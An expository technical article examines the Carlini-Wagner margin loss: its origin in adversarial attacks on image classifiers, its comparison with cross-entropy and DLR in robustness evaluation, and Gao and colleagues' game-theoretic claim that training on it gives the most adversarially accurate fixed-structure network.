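# The Carlini-Wagner margin loss and the largest adversarial accuracy among networks of fixed structure

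## Networks, small perturbations and adversarial accuracy

The Carlini-Wagner margin loss of a classifier on an input is the highest score it gives to any wrong class minus the score it gives to the right class. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced it for attacks on image classifiers, which make barely visible changes to a picture so that a neural network mislabels it. Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, used the same loss for defence and claimed that if a network is trained against it, no other network of the same structure gets more examples right under attack. Whether such training produces the most robust network that an architecture allows depends on what "most robust" means and which networks are compared.

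### Logits and fixed structure

A neural network classifier takes an input $x$, here an image written as a list of pixel intensities between 0 and 1, and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each of $m$ classes. The network predicts the class with the highest logit in $z = (z_1, \dots, z_m)$. Most networks also convert the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so it doesn't change the prediction.

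A network computes its logits by passing the input through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its incoming numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a list of biases, and replaces negative results with zero. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, $\theta$, and training searches for good values of them. The structure is everything that training does not change, such as the number of layers and their widths. A network with two inputs, one hidden layer of three units and three classes has 21 parameters (nine for the hidden layer and twelve for the output layer), and every choice of these 21 numbers gives a member of the family of networks with this structure.

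A fixed-structure class is the set of all networks that share one architecture and differ only in their parameters. Gao and colleagues also restrict each parameter to the range from $-E$ to $E$. This bound matters because multiplying the weights and biases of the last layer by ten makes every logit ten times as large without changing any prediction. Without a bound, a loss that falls as the logits grow could keep falling indefinitely.

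### The attack radius

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the best-known example of an attack in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly and changed each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. They computed whether raising or lowering each value would increase the network's loss, and changed it in that direction. The altered photograph looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon", as Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) recount in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*.

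Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the effect to many small changes adding up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs and the weights have average size $w$. An attacker who shifts every input by $\varepsilon$ in the unfavourable direction moves the score by $\varepsilon w n$. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and weights of average size 0.01, the score moves by almost 1, although each input changes by only about 3% of its range.

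The attack radius $\varepsilon$ is the largest change that the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. For images, this is usually the maximum norm, which measures only the largest change to any pixel value. Carlini and Wagner describe it as a budget under which each pixel may change by up to the limit and any number of pixels may change. The set $B(x,\varepsilon)$ contains all inputs within the attack radius of $x$. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust models, uses $\varepsilon = 8/255$ for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. Such limits are meant to be small enough that the right label is the same everywhere in $B(x,\varepsilon)$, so that any change of prediction there is the network's mistake.

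### Adversarial accuracy and the adversarial 0-1 loss

Let $z_k(x')$ be the logit of class $k$ at the input $x'$. For an example $x$ with right class $y$, the adversarial 0-1 loss is

$$
\ell_{01}(\theta; x, y) =
\begin{cases}
1 & \text{if } \max_{k \neq y} z_k(x') \ge z_y(x') \text{ for some } x' \in B(x,\varepsilon),\\
0 & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

In words, the loss is 1 if the attacker can reach even one point where the right class fails to win outright, and 0 if no such point exists. A tie between the right class and a wrong one counts as an error. Adversarial accuracy is the share of examples with a loss of 0, or

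$$
\text{adversarial accuracy} = 1 - \text{average of } \ell_{01}.
$$

Other papers use different names. Croce and colleagues write "robust accuracy", and Bao and colleagues (2020) write "adversarially robust 0-1 loss" in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*.

A toy classifier shows the calculation. Let each input be a single number between 0 and 1, and let the two logits be $z_1 = t - x$ and $z_2 = x - t$, where the threshold $t$ is the only parameter. The prediction is class 1 below the threshold and class 2 above it. Set $t = 0.50$ and the attack radius to 0.10, and take four examples:

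| Input | Right class | Points the attacker can reach | Adversarial 0-1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 1 | 0.35 to 0.55 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 0.80 to 1.00 | 0 |

The classifier gets all four inputs right with no attacker, but its adversarial accuracy is 50%. The input 0.45 fails because the attacker can push it across the threshold. The attacker can move 0.60 only as far as the threshold, but that input still fails because the logits tie there.

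Nobody can check every point of $B(x,\varepsilon)$ for a real network. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact adversarial accuracy is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which in practice rules it out for large ones. They instead run several attacks and count the examples that the network still classifies correctly under all of them. The resulting accuracy is an upper bound, because a stronger attack might cause more errors. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench list at radius 8/255 scores 75.28% by this measure, against 93.6% on unaltered images. The list includes models up to 2024. The best classifier with no training against attacks reaches 99.5% on unaltered images.

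### Surrogate losses and adversarial training

Ideally, training would minimise the average adversarial 0-1 loss directly, but gradient descent, the method nearly everyone uses to train networks, needs a nonzero slope. It calculates how the loss responds to a minute change in each parameter, then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. The 0-1 loss stays constant except where it jumps, so its slope is either zero or undefined. In the toy example, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.54 leaves adversarial accuracy at exactly 50%, while lowering it from 0.50 by even a tiny amount makes the input 0.60 safe and raises the accuracy to 75%. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, give this discontinuity as the reason gradient methods cannot work on classification error itself.

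The standard remedy is a surrogate loss, a continuous loss that one minimises in place of the 0-1 loss. The most common is cross-entropy,

$$
L_{\mathrm{ce}}(z,y) = \ln\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{m} e^{z_k}\Big) - z_y ,
$$

which equals minus the logarithm of the softmax probability of the right class. It is near 0 when the network gives that class almost all the probability, and it grows as the probability shrinks. Take the toy input 0.45 again, with the attacker at 0.55. As the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.54, the cross-entropy there falls from 0.744 to 0.703. The 0-1 loss is 1 throughout, yet the surrogate registers that the threshold is moving the right way for this example.

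Average cross-entropy also gives an upper bound on the fraction of errors. When a wrong class ties with or beats the right one, the right class has at most half the probability, so the cross-entropy on that example is at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the average is 0.07, at most about a tenth of the examples can be errors. According to Robey and colleagues, this kind of upper bound is what justifies using a surrogate in ordinary training.

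Adversarial training puts the attacker inside the objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formulated it as a minimisation with a maximisation nested inside:

$$
\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x,\varepsilon)} L\big(z_\theta(x'), y\big)\Big].
$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples, and $z_\theta$ denotes the logits of the network with parameters $\theta$. The inner maximum is the worst-case loss of one example, which is the highest value of $L$ within the attack radius. The attacker tries to find this maximum. In the outer minimization, the trainer seeks the parameters that make the average worst-case loss as low as possible.

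In practice the two alternate. Starting from a training image, the program takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, reduces any pixel change larger than $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$, and repeats this several times. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss at the altered image and moves on to the next batch. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on a mixture of clean images and images altered in a single step. On handwritten digits, this cut a network's error rate under the same one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%.

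Repeated small steps are not guaranteed to find the true maximum of the loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times from random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that the search does about as well as gradient-based attacks can, though these attacks could all miss an isolated point with a higher loss. The theory of adversarial training, including the claim of Gao and colleagues, assumes the exact maximum.

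### The margin loss and its sign

The $L$ in adversarial training may be any surrogate. Gao and colleagues put the margin loss there:

$$
L_{\mathrm{cw}}(z,y) = \max_{k \neq y} z_k - z_y .
$$

The Carlini-Wagner margin loss is negative exactly when the prediction is correct, zero at a tie, and positive when a wrong class has the highest logit. Lower values are therefore better for the classifier and worse for the attacker. The margin is this loss with its sign reversed. Authors differ on which of the two they use. Robey and colleagues, for instance, call a wrong-class logit minus the right-class logit the "negative margin".

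Suppose a network gives a picture of a cat the logits 3.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and −0.5 for horse. The margin loss is 1.0 − 3.0 = −2.0, so the prediction is correct with a margin of 2.0. An attacker alters the picture within the attack radius, and the logits become 1.8, 2.1 and −0.2. The margin loss is now 2.1 − 1.8 = 0.3, and the prediction is "dog". The margin loss is negative whenever the prediction is correct and positive whenever it is wrong. Cross-entropy also rises, from 0.15 to 0.91, but with three classes a cross-entropy of 0.91 can occur with either a correct or a wrong prediction. The horse logit doesn't affect the margin loss as long as it stays below the dog logit.

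### Guiding an attacker and ranking networks

A loss can serve two purposes. One is to guide an attacker, who has a single network and a single input and wants a point within the attack radius where the prediction is wrong. In principle, the margin loss suits this purpose perfectly. If its highest value in $B(x,\varepsilon)$ is zero or more, the point that attains it is an error, and if the highest value is negative, no point there is an error. Robey and colleagues prove this for arbitrary networks, except that they do not count a tie as an error. In the toy example with the threshold at 0.50, the worst-case margin losses of the four inputs are −0.40, 0.10, 0 and −0.60, and their signs reproduce the last column of the table.

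The loss must also rank whole networks for the outer minimisation. Signs are no longer enough here, because training compares averages, which also depend on the sizes of the values. The four toy values have a negative average, −0.225, although half the examples fail. Replacing the margin loss with its cube would leave the worst point within each attack radius unchanged, because cubing preserves order. But it would change the average over the examples, and two networks could swap places in the ranking as a result.

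Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, proved that a loss puts all classifiers in the same order as adversarial accuracy does, on every finite data set, only if it is the 0-1 loss multiplied by a positive constant and shifted by an amount that may depend on the label. Their framework covers several kinds of attacker, including the usual one with a fixed attack radius. Such a loss must have the same value on every correct prediction for a given label, and neither of the surrogates above does. With two classes and logits $(s, 0)$, where the first class is right, the prediction is correct for every positive $s$, but the margin loss $-s$ and the cross-entropy $\ln(1+e^{-s})$ both keep falling as $s$ grows.

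The theorem does not by itself refute Gao and colleagues' claim. It covers every measurable scoring function, a far larger collection than the networks of one architecture with parameters in a box, and it requires the loss to rank all these functions correctly. Their claim requires less, because a loss could misrank many of the weaker networks in a fixed-structure class and still rank one with the largest adversarial accuracy first.

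## Why Carlini and Wagner attacked with the margin between logits

The margin loss began as an answer to a practical question: which function should gradient descent follow to fool a network with as small a change as possible? Carlini and Wagner did not fix an attack radius. They chose a target class $t$ and looked for the smallest change $\delta$ that makes the network predict it:

$$
\min_{\delta}\; D(x, x+\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+\delta) = t, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n .
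$$

Here $D$ is a distance, $C$ is the predicted class, and the last condition keeps every pixel value valid. This problem is closely related to an attack within a fixed radius, because an attacker with radius $\varepsilon$ can succeed if the smallest change that reaches some wrong class is no larger than $\varepsilon$.

### From a constraint to a penalty

Like the 0-1 loss, the condition $C(x+\delta)=t$ gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner therefore looked for a continuous function $f$ that is zero or less exactly when the network predicts $t$, and added it to the distance as a penalty:

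$$
\min_{\delta}\; D(x,x+\delta) + c\, f(x+\delta).
$$

The constant $c>0$ sets how much success counts against distance. Take the toy classifier with logits $z_1 = 0.50 - x$ and $z_2 = x - 0.50$, the input 0.20, and class 2 as the target. After a shift of $\delta$ to the right, class 1 leads by $0.6 - 2\delta$. With squared distance and a penalty that stops at zero, the attacker minimises

$$
\delta^2 + c\,\max(0.6 - 2\delta,\, 0).
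$$

If $c$ is below 0.3, the minimum is at $\delta = c$, short of the threshold, and the attack fails. If $c$ is 0.3 or more, the minimum is at $\delta = 0.3$, the smallest shift that gives the two classes equal logits. Without the floor at zero, $c = 0.5$ would give a shift of 0.5, much larger than necessary.

In a real network, a large $c$ makes the attack worse even with the floor, because the first steps of the search reduce $f$ regardless of the distance. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. With $c$ above 1 it always succeeded, but it changed the images more. Carlini and Wagner therefore searched for the smallest $c$ that worked, using 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps in each round.

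### The seven candidates

They compared seven choices of $f$. Write $F_k$ for the softmax probability of class $k$, $L_{\mathrm{ce}}$ for the cross-entropy with $t$ as the label, and

$$
g_F = \max_{i \neq t} F_i - F_t, \qquad g_z = \max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t
$$

for the amount by which the best other class leads the target, in probabilities and in logits. The notation $(u)^+$ means $\max(u,0)$, and $\mathrm{softplus}(u) = \ln(1+e^u)$ is a smooth version of it. The table gives the formulas as printed and the results on 1,000 random MNIST instances, with a target drawn at random from the wrong classes. The change is the average Euclidean length of $\delta$ over successful attacks only.

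| Objective | Printed formula | Average change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | $-L_{\mathrm{ce}} + 1$ | 4.35 | 100% |
| $f_2$ | $(g_F)^+$ | 3.22 | 44% |
| $f_3$ | $\mathrm{softplus}(g_F) - \ln 2$ | 3.47 | 44% |
| $f_4$ | $(0.5 - F_t)^+$ | 4.03 | 55% |
| $f_5$ | $-\ln(2F_t - 2)$ | 3.58 | 100% |
| $f_6$ | $(g_z)^+$ | 3.47 | 100% |
| $f_7$ | $\mathrm{softplus}(g_z) - \ln 2$ | 3.53 | 100% |

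These figures come from runs that used a change of variable to keep pixels valid. The attack writes each pixel as $\tfrac12(\tanh w + 1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, and searches over $w$.

Carlini and Wagner chose $f_6$, the logit margin with a floor at zero. Using logits instead of probabilities mattered far more than whether the floor was sharp or smooth. The logit versions $f_6$ and $f_7$ always succeeded, with nearly equal changes to the input, while their softmax counterparts $f_2$ and $f_3$ failed on more than half of the instances. The lower average change for $f_2$ is not an advantage, because it excludes the failed instances, which are probably the harder ones.

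In Carlini and Wagner's table, cross-entropy always found an adversarial example, with changes about 25% larger than those of $f_6$. The objectives $f_2$, $f_3$ and $f_4$ had lower success rates. These results do not support the paper's statements that cross-entropy performed worst and that the best and worst objectives differed by a factor of three.

Some of the printed formulas are also wrong. The sign of $f_1$ is reversed, so minimising it would lower the target's probability. The logarithm in $f_5$ is undefined for every probability, and $f_4$ requires the target to have at least half of the total probability, although a class can win with less when there are more than two classes. Carlini later turned the list into a test of whether language models can spot errors, *find bug in paper*, with an answer key that marks $f_1$, $f_3$, $f_4$, $f_5$ and $f_7$ as incorrect. But $f_3$ and $f_7$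 do meet the condition, apart from ties, because $\mathrm{softplus}(u)$ exceeds $\ln 2$ exactly when $u$ is positive. The errors do not affect $f_6$, but they leave some doubt about what the runs for $f_1$ and $f_5$ computed. The obvious repair of $f_5$, $-\ln(2F_t)$, differs from cross-entropy only by a constant, yet the rows for $f_1$ and $f_5$ differ.

### Slopes that change by a factor of half a million

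Carlini and Wagner used the objectives' slopes to explain why some worked poorly. They moved in a straight line from a clean image to its adversarial version and found that the target's logit changes almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The logit margin therefore has a roughly constant slope, so a single value of $c$ can balance the margin against the distance throughout.

The softmax probability, by contrast, is almost flat while the target has hardly any probability, and then climbs steeply. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$, or one millionth, at the clean image and $2^{-1}$, or one half, at the nearest adversarial example. To get the search moving, $c$ has to be around a million. Once the search leaves the clean image, the same $c$ is hundreds of thousands of times too large, and the search moves towards the target class regardless of the distance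 from the clean image. In their runs with $f_4$, the average $c$ was $10^6$.

They also applied this explanation to cross-entropy, where it fits less well. The derivative of $-\ln F_t$ with respect to the target's logit is $F_t - 1$, which is close to $-1$ at a clean image because the logarithm cancels the flatness of the probability. The measured gradients therefore account for $f_4$ much better than for $f_1$, which may be why cross-entropy never failed in the table.

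In an untargeted attack, where any wrong class will do, the attacker raises the cross-entropy of the right class $y$. The derivative of this loss with respect to $z_y$ is $F_y - 1$. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) points out that the whole gradient vanishes when the network is nearly certain of the right answer. At a probability of $F_y = 0.999999$, the derivative has magnitude one millionth.

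### Defensive distillation

The paper's immediate target was defensive distillation, a defence by Papernot and colleagues that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The defender trains a network with all logits divided by a temperature $T$ before the softmax. The defender then trains a second network of the same architecture on the first one's output probabilities, also at temperature $T$, and uses this second network with $T = 1$.

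Carlini and Wagner showed that defensive distillation mostly inflates the logits. At a distillation temperature of $T = 100$, the average sum of their absolute values rose from 5.8 to 482. With logits that large, 32-bit arithmetic rounds most softmax probabilities and their gradients to exactly 0, so an attack that works through the softmax has no gradient to follow. Dividing the logits by $T$ made an older cross-entropy attack work, which is strong evidence that the defence had kept the attack from finding adversarial examples without removing them.

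The logit-margin attacks succeeded on every distilled network Carlini and Wagner tested. Distillation increased the Euclidean norm of the changes the attacks needed by about a quarter on MNIST and about four fifths on CIFAR-10, but the altered images still differed little from the originals. Across distillation temperatures from 1 to 100, the correlation between temperature and the distance to an adversarial example was −0.05.

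### The confidence parameter kappa

The final attack uses $f_6$ with an adjustable floor:

$$
f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big).
$$

With $\kappa = 0$, the setting for the main experiments, the penalty disappears as soon as the target's logit equals the largest of the others. With a larger $\kappa$, the penalty keeps falling until the target's logit exceeds every other by $\kappa$. In the toy example, raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 0.2 increases the final shift from 0.3 to 0.4, where class 2 leads by 0.2. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, describe $\kappa$ as a minimum confidence margin and note that at $\kappa = 0$ a slight further change may undo the misclassification.

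A confident adversarial example is also more likely to fool a network that the attacker has never seen. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST and tried examples made for one on the other. The success rate rose steadily with $\kappa$ and came close to 100% when $\kappa$ was about 20. Against a distilled network, it reached 100% only at $\kappa = 40$. Raising $\kappa$ therefore makes the error more secure but requires a larger change to the input. Training can also use a floor of the same form to limit the reward for large margins.

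### From a chosen class to any wrong class

When measuring adversarial accuracy, an attack succeeds if it produces any wrong class. Replacing the target class in $g_z$ with the correct class $y$ and removing the floor gives the margin loss $L_{\mathrm{cw}}$.

The substitution reverses the direction of the search. A targeted attacker minimises $g_z$ because the subtracted logit belongs to the target class, which should win, while an untargeted attacker maximises $L_{\mathrm{cw}}$ because the subtracted logit belongs to the correct class, which should lose. The altered cat picture, with logits 1.8 for cat, 2.1 for dog and −0.2 for horse, succeeds under both attacks. Its targeted loss for dog is negative, $1.8 - 2.1 = -0.3$, and its untargeted loss is positive, $2.1 - 1.8 = 0.3$.

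In symbols, the sign property of the worst-case margin loss is

$$
\max_{x' \in B(x,\varepsilon)} L_{\mathrm{cw}}\big(z(x'),y\big) \ge 0
\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad
\ell_{01}(\theta;x,y) = 1 .
$$

To prove it, suppose first that the maximum is zero or more. Some point in $B(x,\varepsilon)$ attains the maximum, because the logits are continuous and $B(x,\varepsilon)$ is closed and bounded. At that point some wrong class has a logit at least as high as $z_y$, which is an error. Conversely, suppose that some point in $B(x,\varepsilon)$ is an error. The margin loss there is zero or more, so the maximum is too. If the maximum is positive, the attacker can make a wrong class's logit exceed $z_y$, and if it is exactly zero, the attacker can only force a tie.

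Cross-entropy can be higher on an image the network classifies correctly than on one it misclassifies, so even finding its true maximum can miss an error. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (2025) gives an example from CIFAR-10 with two altered versions of one image, both within radius 8/255. In the first version, the right class has a probability of 30.25% and the cross-entropy is 1.196, but the network still classifies the image correctly because each of the other nine classes has a lower probability. In the second, the right class has a probability of 34.74% and the cross-entropy is 1.057, yet the network misclassifies the image. An attacker who keeps the version with the higher cross-entropy would therefore discard the one that fools the network.

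The more classes there are, the further the cross-entropy of a correct prediction can exceed that of a wrong one. With 1,000 classes, a prediction is correct if the right class has just over 0.1% of the probability and every other class has slightly less, but the cross-entropy is about 6.9. If the right class has just under half of the probability and one other class has just over half, the prediction is wrong, but the cross-entropy is about 0.7. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses a similar example to argue that attacker and defender should optimise different objectives.

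### How gradient ascent misses the maximum

The sign property concerns the maximum, which gradient ascent is not guaranteed to reach. Carlini and Wagner warned that a greedy search can get stuck, so they ran theirs from several random starting points near the image.

The inner maximum over classes can also lead a gradient search away from an adversarial input. Suppose the attacker can shift an input by any $\delta$ between −1 and 1, and the logits are 0 for cat, the correct class, $-0.5 + 0.3\delta$ for dog and $-0.6 - 0.9\delta$ for horse. At $\delta = 0$, dog is the strongest wrong class, so the gradient of the margin loss depends only on dog and is positive. The search therefore ends at $\delta = 1$, where the margin loss is −0.2 and the network is still correct. At $\delta = -1$, however, the horse logit is 0.3, so the network misclassifies the input.

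One remedy is to attack each wrong class separately and keep the best result. This doesn't change the goal, because the order of two maxima is interchangeable:

$$
\max_{x'} \max_{k\neq y}\big(z_k(x') - z_y(x')\big) = \max_{k\neq y}\max_{x'} \big(z_k(x') - z_y(x')\big).
$$

In the example, a search that follows only the horse logit goes left from the start and finds the error. This approach requires one run for every wrong class.

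### Later attacks built on the margin

In 2020 Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that became the usual test of robustness. One of them maximises the difference of logits ratio (DLR),

$$
L_{\mathrm{dlr}}(z,y) = \frac{\max_{k\neq y} z_k - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},
$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. The denominator is positive unless the top three logits tie, so the ratio has the same sign as the margin loss. Multiplying all logits by 100, as distillation roughly does, leaves the ratio unchanged. A targeted version puts the logit of one chosen class in the numerator, and the attacker runs it once per class.

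The division may not help much. Many attacks move each pixel by a fixed step and use only the sign of the gradient, and multiplying all the logits by a positive number doesn't change those signs, even with the plain margin loss. Gao, Wang and colleagues compared raw logits with six ways of rescaling them on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with a separate run for each target class. Raw logits produced 5,219 successful attacks and the targeted DLR produced 5,078. The raw margin succeeded on 143 images where DLR failed, and DLR succeeded on two where the raw margin failed.

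Their own minimum-margin attack maximises $z_k - z_y$ for one wrong class at a time. They compared it with single runs using cross-entropy and the ordinary margin loss, at 20 steps per run. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks on four image datasets.

| Loss that the attacker maximises | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 48.27 | 73.60 | 41.89 | 78.78 |
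| Margin loss | 49.13 | 74.55 | 45.08 | 81.19 |
| Margin, one class at a time | 51.36 | 76.52 | 47.56 | 82.97 |

Targeting each wrong class separately improved the attack more than switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss did on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but less on SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet. Part of the gain from targeting classes separately may come from the additional runs. To save time, the final attack tries only the few wrong classes with the highest probabilities on the clean image and stops at the first success. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, trying three wrong classes achieved 99.49% of the success of trying all 99, in about 3% of the computing time.

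### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, ran the same 100-step attack with different losses on 30 trained models. A stronger attack leaves the model with lower accuracy. The margin loss beat plain cross-entropy on 12 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models attacked under the maximum norm, usually by one to three percentage points, but on none of the five MNIST models. It beat the DLR loss on all 30 models.

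The largest difference arose on a model that the cross-entropy attack had little effect on. Its accuracy was 79.12% under that attack and 40.07% under the margin attack, so testing with cross-entropy alone would have made the model look almost twice as robust as it was.

A modified cross-entropy from Yu and colleagues beat the margin loss on 29 of the 30 models. They divide the logits by the gap between the top two, multiply them by a factor recomputed at every step, and then take the cross-entropy. They attribute the weakness of plain cross-entropy to floating-point error, in particular to tiny gradients that the computer rounds to zero. That explains why rescaling helps cross-entropy, but it can't fully explain the lead over the margin loss, which contains no exponentials that could round to zero. They also note that the margin loss ignores most of the logits.

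The cat, dog and horse example shows how that can matter. Cross-entropy takes both wrong classes into account, and at $\delta = 0$ the steep slope of the horse logit outweighs the gentle slope of the dog logit. Gradient ascent on cross-entropy therefore goes left and finds the error that gradient ascent on the margin loss misses, even though the margin loss is the one with the exact maximum.

In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (April 2026), Al-Najjar and Jelasity start their attack with cross-entropy loss and switch to DLR for the main search. On one CIFAR-10 model, cross-entropy alone reduced accuracy to 70.28%, DLR alone to 68.23%, and the combination to 67.67%. Adding a few steps before the main search to push the image away from the class with the lowest logit lowered this to 67.44%. Separate DLR runs for several target classes reached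 67.29%, but took about seven times as long. On all eight models where they ran both losses, DLR beat cross-entropy, and starting with DLR before using cross-entropy for the main search did worse than DLR alone.

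## The claim that training on the margin loss gives the most robust network

Gao and colleagues used the margin loss to train networks rather than attack them. They asked whether, among the networks people actually train, one is optimally robust against every attack. They answered with game theory, the study of players whose best choices depend on what the others choose.

### One network or a random mixture

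Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues started this line of work with a game in which the classifier and the attacker choose at the same time. Most of the early studies used linear classifiers, mainly for spam filtering. The usual solution of such a game is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own. Such a pair may not exist if each player must make one definite choice. Every network has some weak spot that the attacker can target. Another network handles that attack better but is weak elsewhere, so the attacker changes target again.

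Later authors obtained equilibria by giving the players more options. According to Gao and colleagues, Pinot and colleagues proved that their version of the game has no equilibrium when the players choose without randomness, and that choosing randomly among classifiers is more robust. Bose and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists if the attacker chooses among certain probability distributions and the set of classifiers is convex, meaning that it contains the average of any two of its members.

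Networks with a fixed structure do not form a convex set. A network with a single hidden unit can compute $\max(x,0)$ or $\max(-x,0)$, but the average of these two functions is $|x|/2$, which requires two hidden units. Gao and colleagues objected that the equilibrium results therefore have little relevance to practice, where people train one network with a given depth and width. They kept the single network and changed the order in which the players move.

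### The classifier moves first

Their game is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower replies after seeing the move. The classifier leads by choosing parameters $\theta$ from the box $[-E,E]^K$, where $K$ is the number of parameters. The attacker follows by choosing a function $A$ that assigns to each input $x$ a shift $A(x)$ no larger than the attack radius. The payoff is the expected loss on the shifted inputs,

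$$
\varphi(\theta,A) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(z_\theta(x+A(x)),\,y\big)\Big].
$$

The classifier chooses its parameters $\theta$ to minimize the payoff, and the attacker chooses an attack $A$ to maximize it. A pair $(\theta^*,A^*)$ is a Stackelberg equilibrium if $A^*$ is a best attack on $\theta^*$ and no other parameters give a lower payoff when the attacker responds with a best attack on them.

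When the toy classifier's threshold is 0.50 and the attack radius is 0.10, the best attack under the margin loss moves the class 1 inputs (0.20 and 0.45) up by 0.10 and the class 2 inputs (0.60 and 0.90) down by 0.10. The payoff, which is the average worst-case margin loss, is then −0.225.

This order of play matches practice, where the developer fixes the network's parameters and the attacker then studies them. It also prevents the two sides from endlessly responding to each other, because the parameters can't change after the attacker responds.

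### Why an equilibrium exists and solves adversarial training

One of the two parts of the paper's Theorem 3.5 is that the game has an equilibrium for any continuous loss. A standard theorem gives this when both players' sets of choices are compact, which for a set of parameter vectors means closed and bounded. The box is compact, but the set of all attack functions is not if there are infinitely many possible inputs, so Gao and colleagues needed a direct argument. They took a sequence of networks, each paired with a best attack, whose payoffs approach the lowest possible value. Because the box is compact, some of these networks converge to a network inside it, and continuity ensures that this network attains the lowest value.

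The same result follows from the continuity of the worst-case loss. If the parameters change by a distance $d$, the logits at every point change by at most $\Delta d$, where $\Delta$ depends on the architecture, the box and the attack radius. The margin loss then changes by at most $\sqrt{2}\,\Delta d$ at every point within the attack radius, so its maximum there also changes by at most that amount. The average worst-case loss is therefore continuous in the parameters, so it has a minimum on the closed and bounded box.

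The other part of the theorem is that the equilibrium network solves the adversarial training problem of Mądry and colleagues. The attacker can choose the shift of each input separately, so the way to maximise the average loss is to maximise the loss on every example:

$$
\max_A \varphi(\theta,A) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)} L\big(z_\theta(x'),y\big)\Big].
$$

The right-hand side is the average worst-case loss, which adversarial training minimises over $\theta$. If the same input can occur with two different labels, the equation may not hold, because one shift may not be worst for both. Letting the shift depend on the label as well as the input fixes this.

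Theorem 3.5 gives no reason to prefer the margin loss. With cross-entropy as the payoff, the equilibrium is the network that adversarial training on cross-entropy would ideally produce. Gao and colleagues measure robustness at this stage by the average worst-case loss, so training on each loss yields the most robust network as measured by that loss. The definition of adversarial accuracy does not depend on the training loss, which is why the paper's main claim is about adversarial accuracy.

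### What the bound on the parameters costs

Gao and colleagues assume "without loss of generality" that the network's parameters lie in a box, but they give no proof. The assumption is harmless for adversarial accuracy in the ordinary layered networks they define, because the parameters of such a network can be scaled down to fit any box without changing its predictions.

The function that replaces negative numbers with zero, known as ReLU, satisfies $\mathrm{ReLU}(cu) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ for every positive $c$. Take a network with $D$ layers, where layer $l$ has weights $W_l$ and biases $b_l$ and turns the numbers $x_{l-1}$ from the previous layer into $x_l$. Multiply all weights by $c$ and the biases of layer $l$ by $c^l$. If layer $l-1$ now passes on $c^{l-1}x_{l-1}$, then layer $l$ computes

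$$
\mathrm{ReLU}\big(cW_l\,c^{\,l-1}x_{l-1} + c^{\,l}b_l\big) = c^{\,l}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_l x_{l-1}+b_l\big) = c^{\,l}x_l .
$$

The input is not rescaled, so the pattern holds from the first layer on. Whether or not the last layer has a ReLU, every logit is $c^D$ times its old value. The logits therefore keep the same order at every input, including ties, so the adversarial accuracy doesn't change. If the largest parameter has absolute value $M > E$, setting $c = E/M$ brings every parameter into the box.

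Suppose a network with one hidden unit computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(4x-2)$ and has the logits $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 2h$, which tie at $x = 0.625$. Scaling with $c = 1/4$ brings the parameters into the box from −1 to 1. The hidden unit becomes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$, and the logits become $z_1 = 0.0625$ and $z_2 = 0.5h$, which still tie at $x = 0.625$.

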